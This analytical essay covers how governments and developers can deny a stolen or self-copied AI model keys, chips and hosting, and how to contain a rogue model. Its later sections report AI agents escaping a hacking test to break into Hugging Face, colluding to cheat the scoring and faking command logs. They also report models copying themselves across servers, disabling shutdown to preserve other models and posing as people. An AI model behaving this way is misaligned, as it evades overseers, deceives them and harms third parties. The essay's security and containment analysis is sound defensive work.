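Some strategists want governments to threaten sabotage so that they never have to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

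The paper's argument starts from a race to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task. If one state wins, it could use the system to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and destroy them, so the rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because a leading project needs very large data centres, which are hard to hide and, in the paper's view, impractical to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders. A state that understands this won't try to win outright, because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt.

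The paper describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. It places the theft of model weights at the same level as covert sabotage. On this view, the first version of the test case would be an early move in that escalation, and an American response would be the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on incentives than on law, which would give them little help. Building a powerful AI system breaks no international obligation, so it gives other states no grounds for countermeasures. A system that a rival might build in two years is not an imminent peril. Bombing a data centre would be a use of force, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

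Detection is a serious problem for the proposal. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was, because they can see chips and buildings but not a better algorithm. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for clearer and earlier thresholds for action. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more spying, inspections and AI inspectors that would report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. These measures could help with a giant training project, but they would do less to detect a ministry running a stolen model on a few hundred chips, because from the outside it would look like any other office with a computer room.

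Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, while MAIM threatens a first strike on a project whose purpose may be disputed. The targeted state might consider the strike an act of war and respond accordingly. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, to build data centres far from cities and to leave ordinary consumer services alone. That would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but it's hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing on rules for sabotaging each other while neither admits to doing it.

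Copies limit what sabotage can achieve even when it works. Engineers save a model's weights regularly during training, so a project can resume from a backup on other machines. A finished model survives the destruction of every data centre that ran it if somebody has kept the file. Gruetzemacher raises a harder version of the problem for a model that resists control, which might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the emergency measures ended. (Those measures can extend to shutting down parts of the internet.)

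The threat of sabotage might still discourage a government from building a huge project on stolen weights, because such a project needs a data centre large enough to be a target. It would not make the government give up its copy of the weights. Destroying the data centre would delay the project until the government could replace the chips, which could take years for a country that can't buy them openly.

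## Denying a stolen model keys, chips and hosting

Governments and developers have milder ways to stop somebody running a stolen model than destroying a data centre. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, a decrypted one needs chips to run, and a holder who owns no chips has to rent them. Denying the key is more effective than denying hosting, because a holder who loses one host may find another in an afternoon.

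### A terabyte locked by 32 bytes

Encryption at rest keeps a file scrambled while it is in storage. The standard method, AES-256, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key, however large the file is. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A thief who has only the encrypted file can still try to bribe somebody for the key, so the developer should destroy it. This makes the stolen copy permanently unreadable, which has much the same effect as recovering it. To keep access to its own model, the developer first re-encrypts its copy under a new key, then destroys every copy of the old one.

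Finding every copy of a key takes some care, because keys turn up in backups and in the memory of servers that recently used them. Amazon's key-management service waits at least seven days before deleting a key, in case of a mistake, though customers can disable the key immediately. Still, a developer can know where its keys have been, especially if it keeps the master key in a device that never releases it, whereas it doesn't know where a thief's copies of the model have gone.

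### Protecting weights while they run

A chip needs a model's unencrypted weights to run it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for large models. A busy frontier model therefore sits decrypted on many machines around the clock, and those machines would be a thief's best target.

Confidential computing makes that harder. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory even the machine's own administrator can't read. Nvidia has published a design for AI companies that want to install their models on customers' machines without revealing the weights. It works roughly like this:

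1. The developer delivers the weights encrypted.
2. The customer's hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed proof is called attestation.
3. A key service compares the proof with a policy that the developer has set.
4. If they match, the service releases the key, and the enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

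According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), these recent Nvidia chips also encrypt the connections between processors, so somebody tapping the cables would learn nothing useful. The protection inside the chip's memory is weaker than it sounds. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights are stored there unencrypted and the hardware only controls who may read them, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow.

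Slower performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But *AI Security Priorities* still lists confidential computing for weights as work to be done, ranking it fourth in importance on its agenda.

With this arrangement, an intruder who takes over the host machine should get only the encrypted file. The arrangement might also have prevented the miqu leak, because Mistral's customer had received that model in usable form. Insiders at the developer are a harder problem, because somebody there has to write the key service's policy and approve the software. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest isolating the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer can't access them directly. They also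 warn that one insecure backup can defeat the scheme.

### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, cites an attack that leaks data from Intel's enclaves through the processor's performance counters. In October 2025 academics published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted the keys a processor uses to prove its identity. With those keys, an ordinary machine could pose as a protected one, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU protections.

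Intel and AMD answered that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. Vendors who build on the chips also exclude these attacks. For example, Cohere's *Security Model* excludes attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware.

How much this matters depends on where the hardware is. A thief in another country who holds only the encrypted file has to trick the key service into releasing the key, and the developer can configure that service to refuse any machine it hasn't registered, even if the machine's proof looks valid. A customer abroad who runs the model in his own building already has a registered machine, and his government can order him to open it. A developer that installs a frontier model in a permissive jurisdiction should assume that the local intelligence service could eventually extract the weights.

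RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. The design is meant to prevent theft and can do nothing about a decrypted copy that has already left the site.

### Encrypted files and keys in export law

American export law exempts most encrypted transfers but still controls the decryption key. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts a file only if it stays encrypted to a recognised standard until it reaches its intended recipient, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and it is not deliberately stored in an arms-embargoed country. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without a licence, even if the weights are export-controlled.

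The exemption allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person, so somebody who encrypts stolen weights with his own key and sends them to his own server in Serbia could argue that he hasn't exported anything yet. The exemption was probably not written with thieves in mind, and he wouldn't gain much from the argument, because the theft is a crime anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016) requires anyone who passes on a means of access, such as a key, to have authorisation if they know that this will release controlled technology or software without permission. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, a December 2024 amendment gives a software licence key the same classification as the software it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence.

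If an insider sells the 32-byte key to a Chinese military-intelligence officer who already has the encrypted weights, the insider needs a licence, just as he would to send the whole terabyte. But since ECCN 4E091 was removed, sending weights to most buyers requires no licence, so sending them the key doesn't either.

### Expiry dates

Ordinary software often checks a licence server or stops working on a set date. This doesn't work for unencrypted weights because the check would have to be in the program that runs them, and whoever holds the weights can use a different program.

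An expiry date on model weights can work if it depends on a key. The key service could release keys for a day at a time, and the enclave would erase the weights from its memory unless the developer renewed permission. If thieves stole a customer's entire server, the developer would stop renewing and the model would be unusable within a day. Expiry makes the model less reliable, since a hospital that depended on it would lose access whenever the key service failed. Expiry also doesn't help if somebody breaks into the enclave during that day and copies the decrypted weights, because the copies work without a key.

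### Weights that resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves, so that a holder can't easily train a dangerous skill back into the model. Most early attempts worked poorly. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for making a model forget.

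O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did much better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by removing texts related to biological weapons from the training data before the model ever saw them. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, held out against 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that attack took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

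or about nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed. This is impressive for a defence that used to fail in minutes, but a government with a stolen model can afford more than nine hours on one chip. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Training a model on jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals) was usually the most damaging. The defences differed in strength, so they may be worth having against a hobbyist who downloads a leaked model and spends only a weekend trying to tamper with it.

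Resistance to retraining does not stop a holder from using the model for what it already does well. A spy agency that stole a model to write software or analyse documents would have no reason to retrain it on anything the developer had removed.

### How many chips one copy needs

Once someone holds decrypted weights, the next step is to deny them the chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the test case would just fit on thirteen. Running the model also takes working memory, and H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice the holder needs two servers with sixteen chips in total.

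American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 at 8 bits this gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and sixteen of them come to about 253,000.

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for chips in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals about 758 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the stolen model at once. The newer H200 has the same TPP but more memory, so a copy fits on eight chips and 94 copies fit under the threshold.

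The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries to train advanced models. The rule's threshold suits that purpose fairly well, but the rule was never meant to find a single stolen model. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take about ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. Further training of a stolen model takes far less computation. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which the same chips could do in under twenty minutes. The rule therefore hinders a laboratory that wants to build the stolen model's successor but hardly affects one that wants to adapt the model.

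Large-scale service falls in between. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. Copies of a model answering different customers don't need to work as one, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Training a big model that way would be much harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

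The rule keeps applying after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia gradually rents more capacity to a Chinese customer and passes the threshold, it needs a licence from then on, even if it had no part in the original export. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. A company might falsely claim that exemption while running a stolen chatbot, though the chatbot's power use and traffic would look unusual for an online shop.

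The rule doesn't affect most holders in the test case. A broker based in Serbia is not a company from an embargoed country. A Chinese intelligence service would probably use chips inside China, where older controls apply to the chips themselves and where Huawei makes its own. The rule also can't distinguish a customer running a stolen model from one running a free model, because it measures capacity.

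### Knowing where the chips are

Chip controls do little to keep chips from whoever holds a stolen model if smugglers can get round them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Even if an eight-chip server cost $500,000, which is a high estimate, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers, enough to run 2,500 copies of the stolen model at two servers per copy. If customs officers stopped 99% of smuggled chips, the remaining 1% would still be more than enough to run a few private copies.

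Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to the uranium needed for nuclear weapons and want governments to know where every high-end chip is. One proposed method is a location ping, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a round trip of five milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore can't be in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if a smuggler extracts the key and replies from another machine.

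The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the bill would be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

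The industry has given mixed signals about whether the checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is believable because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips.

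The committee's version may be weaker than its supporters hope. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of pings, and Rehman points out that a data centre warned of an inspection can move incriminating equipment first. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It would apply when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover most chips already abroad unless they changed hands.

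The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States sell more chips abroad, because officials would no longer have to choose between blocking sales and tolerating smuggling. That is a reasonable argument about trade, but the checks would work slowly against a stolen model, by making it harder for a state or company to collect thousands of chips unnoticed. A ping shows where a chip is but not what it is running, and the bill calls for a way to verify diversion, not a way to switch the chip off. Nvidia has publicly rejected building a "kill switch" into its chips, partly because hackers might learn to use it.

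Congress is also considering a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). An engineer who reported smuggled servers might also know which model they were running, which a ping could not reveal.

### What a cloud company can see

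A broker who owns no servers can rent them. At $3 an hour per chip, sixteen H100s cost about $1,150 a day, and the order would look like any start-up's. Cloud companies check that a customer can pay and isn't on a sanctions list, but they have little reason to ask a small customer which model it plans to run.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal. The November 2026 rule requires careful checks of who directly or indirectly owns a customer. These checks should catch a Chinese company hiding behind a subsidiary in Singapore, but they would probably pass a broker who has a new company in Cyprus and a passport that raises no suspicion.

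Confidential computing can make stolen models harder to detect, because the enclave that keeps a cloud company from copying a customer's model also keeps it from seeing whether that model is stolen. Cohere notes that an outsider can still observe the timing and size of the traffic, and that the operator can still stop the machine. A cloud company could therefore cut off a suspect without seeing the weights, but it would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the developer's tests of the model's answers.

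Sites that let people publish models are in a better position because they hold the file. They can compare each upload with a list of hashes of stolen models, and with weight fingerprints if somebody has altered the file. Removing a one-terabyte model the same day would stop most hobbyists from finishing the download, which takes 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Somebody with a server on a 10-gigabit line could download it in 13 minutes. If the thief distributes the model by torrent, as happened with LLaMA, no hosting site can remove it.

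### What a notice changes for the host

A letter from the developer can change a host's legal position even if the host never replies, because many of the relevant laws depend on what the host knows. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for a customer's illegal file as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once the host knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

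A notice that gives the file's exact address and a matching hash probably passes this test, especially if the developer adds proof that it has never published the model. A notice based on a statistical fingerprint of an altered copy may fail, since the host could fairly say it needed an expert to follow the argument. A developer could improve its chances by attaching a short report from a neutral laboratory.

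In the United States, Section 230 probably lets a site ignore a civil trade-secret complaint, but it doesn't protect the site from federal prosecution for knowingly keeping stolen secrets. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the host meant to benefit someone other than the owner. This is hard to prove about a company that stores files for a flat fee, but easier if the company kept selling access to a model after learning that it was stolen. If the weights left the country unlawfully, the notice also gives the host the knowledge that General Prohibition Ten requires.

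Most reputable companies won't study these questions for long, because a customer who pays $1,150 a day isn't worth a lawsuit and their terms of service usually let them close the account. Sanctioned hosts that specialise in ignoring complaints won't act on one about a stolen model.

A takedown notice can also alert the thief, because EU law generally requires a host to tell a customer why it removed their file. The developer should therefore ask the host to keep its access logs before requesting deletion, and should consult the police first if they hope to arrest the customer.

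### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen model also loses value on its own as free models catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates rely on benchmark scores, which probably make the trailing models look a little better than they are in everyday work.

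If progress continues at a steady pace, a stolen model's remaining lead is roughly

months ahead at the theft − months since the theft.

A thief who takes a model that is already on sale therefore has perhaps three to nine months before anybody can download something as good. If he takes one that the developer has held back for another four months, he has seven to thirteen. A reply to a request for mutual legal assistance can take 6 to 24 months, so it might well arrive after that period has ended.

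The broker loses the most as a stolen model ages. Suppose a buyer would pay $50 million for a six-month lead and proportionally less for a shorter one. If police scare off the broker's customers or close his servers, each month of delay costs him about $8 million. After six months, the buyer can use a free model without risking sanctions, so a delay that would achieve little against most thieves can ruin the broker's business.

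An intelligence service loses less from being denied these resources, because it may value the model for a particular job. It can also study the stolen weights to learn how the developer built the model, then apply those lessons to its own next model. If that next model has open weights, the theft itself shortens the developer's lead.

The estimate also depends on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models. A government that restricted these releases to reduce misuse would also make stolen closed models valuable for longer. The estimate doesn't apply to a public leak, because a leaked frontier model becomes the best free model as soon as somebody posts it, and the developer has no lead over free models until it builds something better.

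## When the model copies itself out

Arrests, sanctions and lawsuits all put pressure on people. If a model copies its own weights to a server abroad, there may be no person to pressure, because an AI system has no legal personality and no court can charge it, fine it or hold it in contempt. There may also be nobody who wants to protect the copy. This matters only if a model can copy itself out, and evidence from 2026 suggests that current models can carry out some of the steps.

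### Copying in the laboratory

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of whether models can spread from one computer to another by themselves. The researchers pointed an AI agent at machines with security flaws it didn't know about in advance. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke into a machine and left a working model running there, along with a copy of the agent's own instructions.

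Two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The larger one, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% while running on a single chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Anthropic's best model a year earlier had managed about 5%, and that each successful copy took about 50 minutes. A copy could make further copies, and tokenfeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast* reports that one chain ran through computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India.

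The 81% figure is less alarming than it looks because Claude and GPT were copying Qwen's weights, which anyone can download, and had no access to their own. The test therefore measured how well a model can break into a weakly defended machine and set up a server, but not whether it can get its own weights out of a guarded data centre, which is probably the hardest step.

Size is another obstacle. At 8 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 27 gigabytes. The model in the test case is 37 times as large and needs two servers with sixteen high-end chips. The owner of such hardware is much more likely to notice an intruder. For a small model, the main limit is the supply of vulnerable machines. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts needs three attempts, on average, to produce a successor, and it can make more.

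Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was fast approaching a point when nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using self-replicating agents. Ladish's warning fits small open models better than frontier ones, at least for now.

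A model might also copy weights without being asked. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, quoted in bks-lab's *AI Weekly #14/2026* (2026), reported that models in an experiment defied their instructions, disabled shutdown and exfiltrated weights to preserve other models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to exploit software flaws inside a sealed environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

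*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to look for clues about how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group.

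Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model the system used, and that it had told the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

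### Did any weights leave?

No one has confirmed that a model's weights left its developer's servers in any of the incidents disclosed by early December 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face controlled outside machines, but the models kept running in OpenAI's data centres. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Ending those runs would not have stopped a copy of the model running abroad.

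OpenAI's technical report describes at least one of the company's own cryptographic keys reaching an outside site, but it does not describe any copying of weights. A frontier model is much harder to move unnoticed than a key because it is far larger. One of the larger files the agents took from a third party was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of the model in the test case.

The public still has to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike help check its findings, but Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the part of the incident on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

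The agents' own records are also imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran, though they saw only small-scale cases. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Records of network traffic, kept where no agent can edit them, would be much better evidence than transcripts of whether the weights were copied out.

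METR, the research organisation that employs two of the investigators, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

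OpenAI's clean-up shows that a developer can struggle to account for even the copies under its own control. By 23 July the company had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models behind the attack and had locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that it had missed.

A model might not need to copy itself out. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, expects that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. The developer would own the machines, so if it discovered the operation, it could switch them off without a foreign government's help.

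### Who can be charged, sued or served?

*Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, distinguishes attacks by people who use AI from attacks by the AI itself. Criminal law handles the first kind much better. The main American hacking offences require somebody to access a computer knowingly or intentionally without permission, and engineers who believed they were running a sealed test did not intend any such access. Prosecutors would have a better case against a developer that knew its agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue.

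A victim who sues the developer for negligence doesn't have to prove intent, only that the developer was careless. Early warnings would be important evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of the company's teams had seen an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May.

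Even a careless developer may owe little, since American courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. A hosting company that spent a month cleaning its servers might recover almost nothing. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that it acted autonomously, although they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software, but only products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim. A research model that its developer never released may not be covered.

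The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent. If a model moved itself to a server in an embargoed country, the developer might therefore have to argue that it had not exported anything. This argument is plausible because the rules assume that a person sent the item, but no court has considered it.

A human helper may be easier to identify than to convict. An employee whom the model tricked had no criminal intent. An employee whom it persuaded knew what they were doing, but trade-secret theft requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and a person who acted out of sympathy for the model may not have had that intent. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, federal hacking law has generally not applied to people who misuse files they had permission to open. California's computer-crime law is broader and punishes knowingly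 copying data without permission, so a prosecutor might start there.

The developer keeps whatever rights it had in the weights and can serve a court order on the company whose machines hold them. That company starts out as a victim or a deceived supplier. Once it receives convincing notice, it can no longer plead ignorance, and the developer may have a trade-secret claim against it if it keeps the model.

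A model may also have money, perhaps in a cryptocurrency wallet. Governments sometimes confiscate money by suing the money itself, without charging anyone. But they still have to connect the money to a crime, and most crimes require a person who acted with intent.

### Three months to tell Australia

The host can't help until someone tells it about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The Australian publication Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another late cross-border disclosure.

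Australia is a close American ally with a capable cybersecurity agency, so the delay can't be blamed on a hostile or incompetent government. The reporting duties in California, New York and the EU don't require a developer to warn the country where the harm occurred. Hugging Face heard on the day OpenAI made the connection, but it had already found the intrusion and published its own account. A victim that has noticed nothing depends on the developer to find the problem and disclose it, even though disclosure may invite a lawsuit.

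After three months, a model that had copied itself could have made many more copies, and the access logs showing where they went would probably be gone.

### When the customer is a model

Once warned, an honest host will probably want the model gone. The model may be tying up expensive chips, and a fictitious customer can't sue the host for closing the account. The Hugging Face case is encouraging. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had removed the intruders and rebuilt its affected machines before it knew whose intruders they were, and its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation.

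The model may resist in ways that an abandoned file can't. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes a model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. A model with the same skills could pose as an indignant customer, answering the host's emails with forged company papers. If the developer had sent the host a takedown notice under American copyright law, the model could file an objection under a false name, and the developer would then have to sue to keep the weights offline.

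The host should therefore cut the machine's network connection before it contacts the customer, even though it would normally give notice first. It should also save the access logs. If investigators need the disk as evidence, the host can encrypt it so that only the developer has the key. This preserves the evidence without leaving another usable copy of the model on site.

Hosts may also need their own tools to investigate. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

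### Plans for losing control

Cutting off one server is enough only if the model is nowhere else. Gruetzemacher focuses on the most serious cases, in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and people could rein it in only at enormous cost, if at all. He thinks response plans are useful only when control can still be regained. For cases where it can't, he recommends changing infrastructure in advance so that regaining control becomes possible, even if costly, for example by giving power systems physical switches that no software can override.

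He also separates a model that works against its operators from systems that slip out of control by accident, such as trading programs that react to each other faster than people can follow. Accidents need automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market. An adversary adapts, so people have to escalate step by step. He sorts the measures for both into three classes of severity:

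| Class | Model working against human control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against the model | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, checks by people |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic damage | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

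A model on one rented server in Panama would call for a class 0 response. If it had copied itself to a dozen hosting companies, it would call for class 1, and the most promising measure would be denying it computing power, because a frontier model can't run without many chips. In either class, containment comes before removing the threat. If the authorities reconnected the network before finding the remaining copies, they would have to contain the model again.

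Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how to detect such an event, how to verify it and how rival governments would react. Leaving these out is reasonable for a first framework, but they are most of what makes a copy in a permissive jurisdiction hard to deal with.

Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, cover a wider range of events. They rated 12 scenarios from earlier writing on how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. From these ratings they derived three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss does great damage but can still be contained with difficulty, and a "strict" loss ends in human extinction. A model that copied itself to a single honest host would be a deviation, and one that spread and began attacking hospitals would be a bounded loss.

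Most of their playbook is about prevention. They would limit where companies use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that fills in spreadsheets, for instance, doesn't need access to the storage that holds its own weights. They also call for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out. Gruetzemacher mentions two RAND papers from 2025 with similar aims, one by Somani and colleagues on organisational readiness and coordination, and one by Boudreaux and colleagues on the institutions that would have to respond.

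### RAND's rehearsals

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise by the American research organisation RAND. Participants played the president's senior national-security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to recommend what the president should do.

Participants had the most trouble deciding whom to blame. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A president would want China's help against a rogue model, but would threaten China if its government had launched the attack. Many participants also thought that current capabilities were too weak, and that a rogue AI which had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to stop. To prepare, participants prioritised faster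 analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

The Hugging Face case supports their concern about attribution. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognise its own agents, even though the two companies were on good terms and OpenAI had the records. Two rival governments would probably take longer and believe each other less.

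### Three last resorts

If a rogue model had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, a government might consider drastic measures that it could take quickly and alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three such measures. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable.

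One option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test some 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. But most of Hawaii's lights stayed on, and shielded or unplugged computers might survive a pulse. Covering the world's data centres would take many warheads, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack. The pulses would also hit hospitals, water systems and the equipment people would need for recovery.

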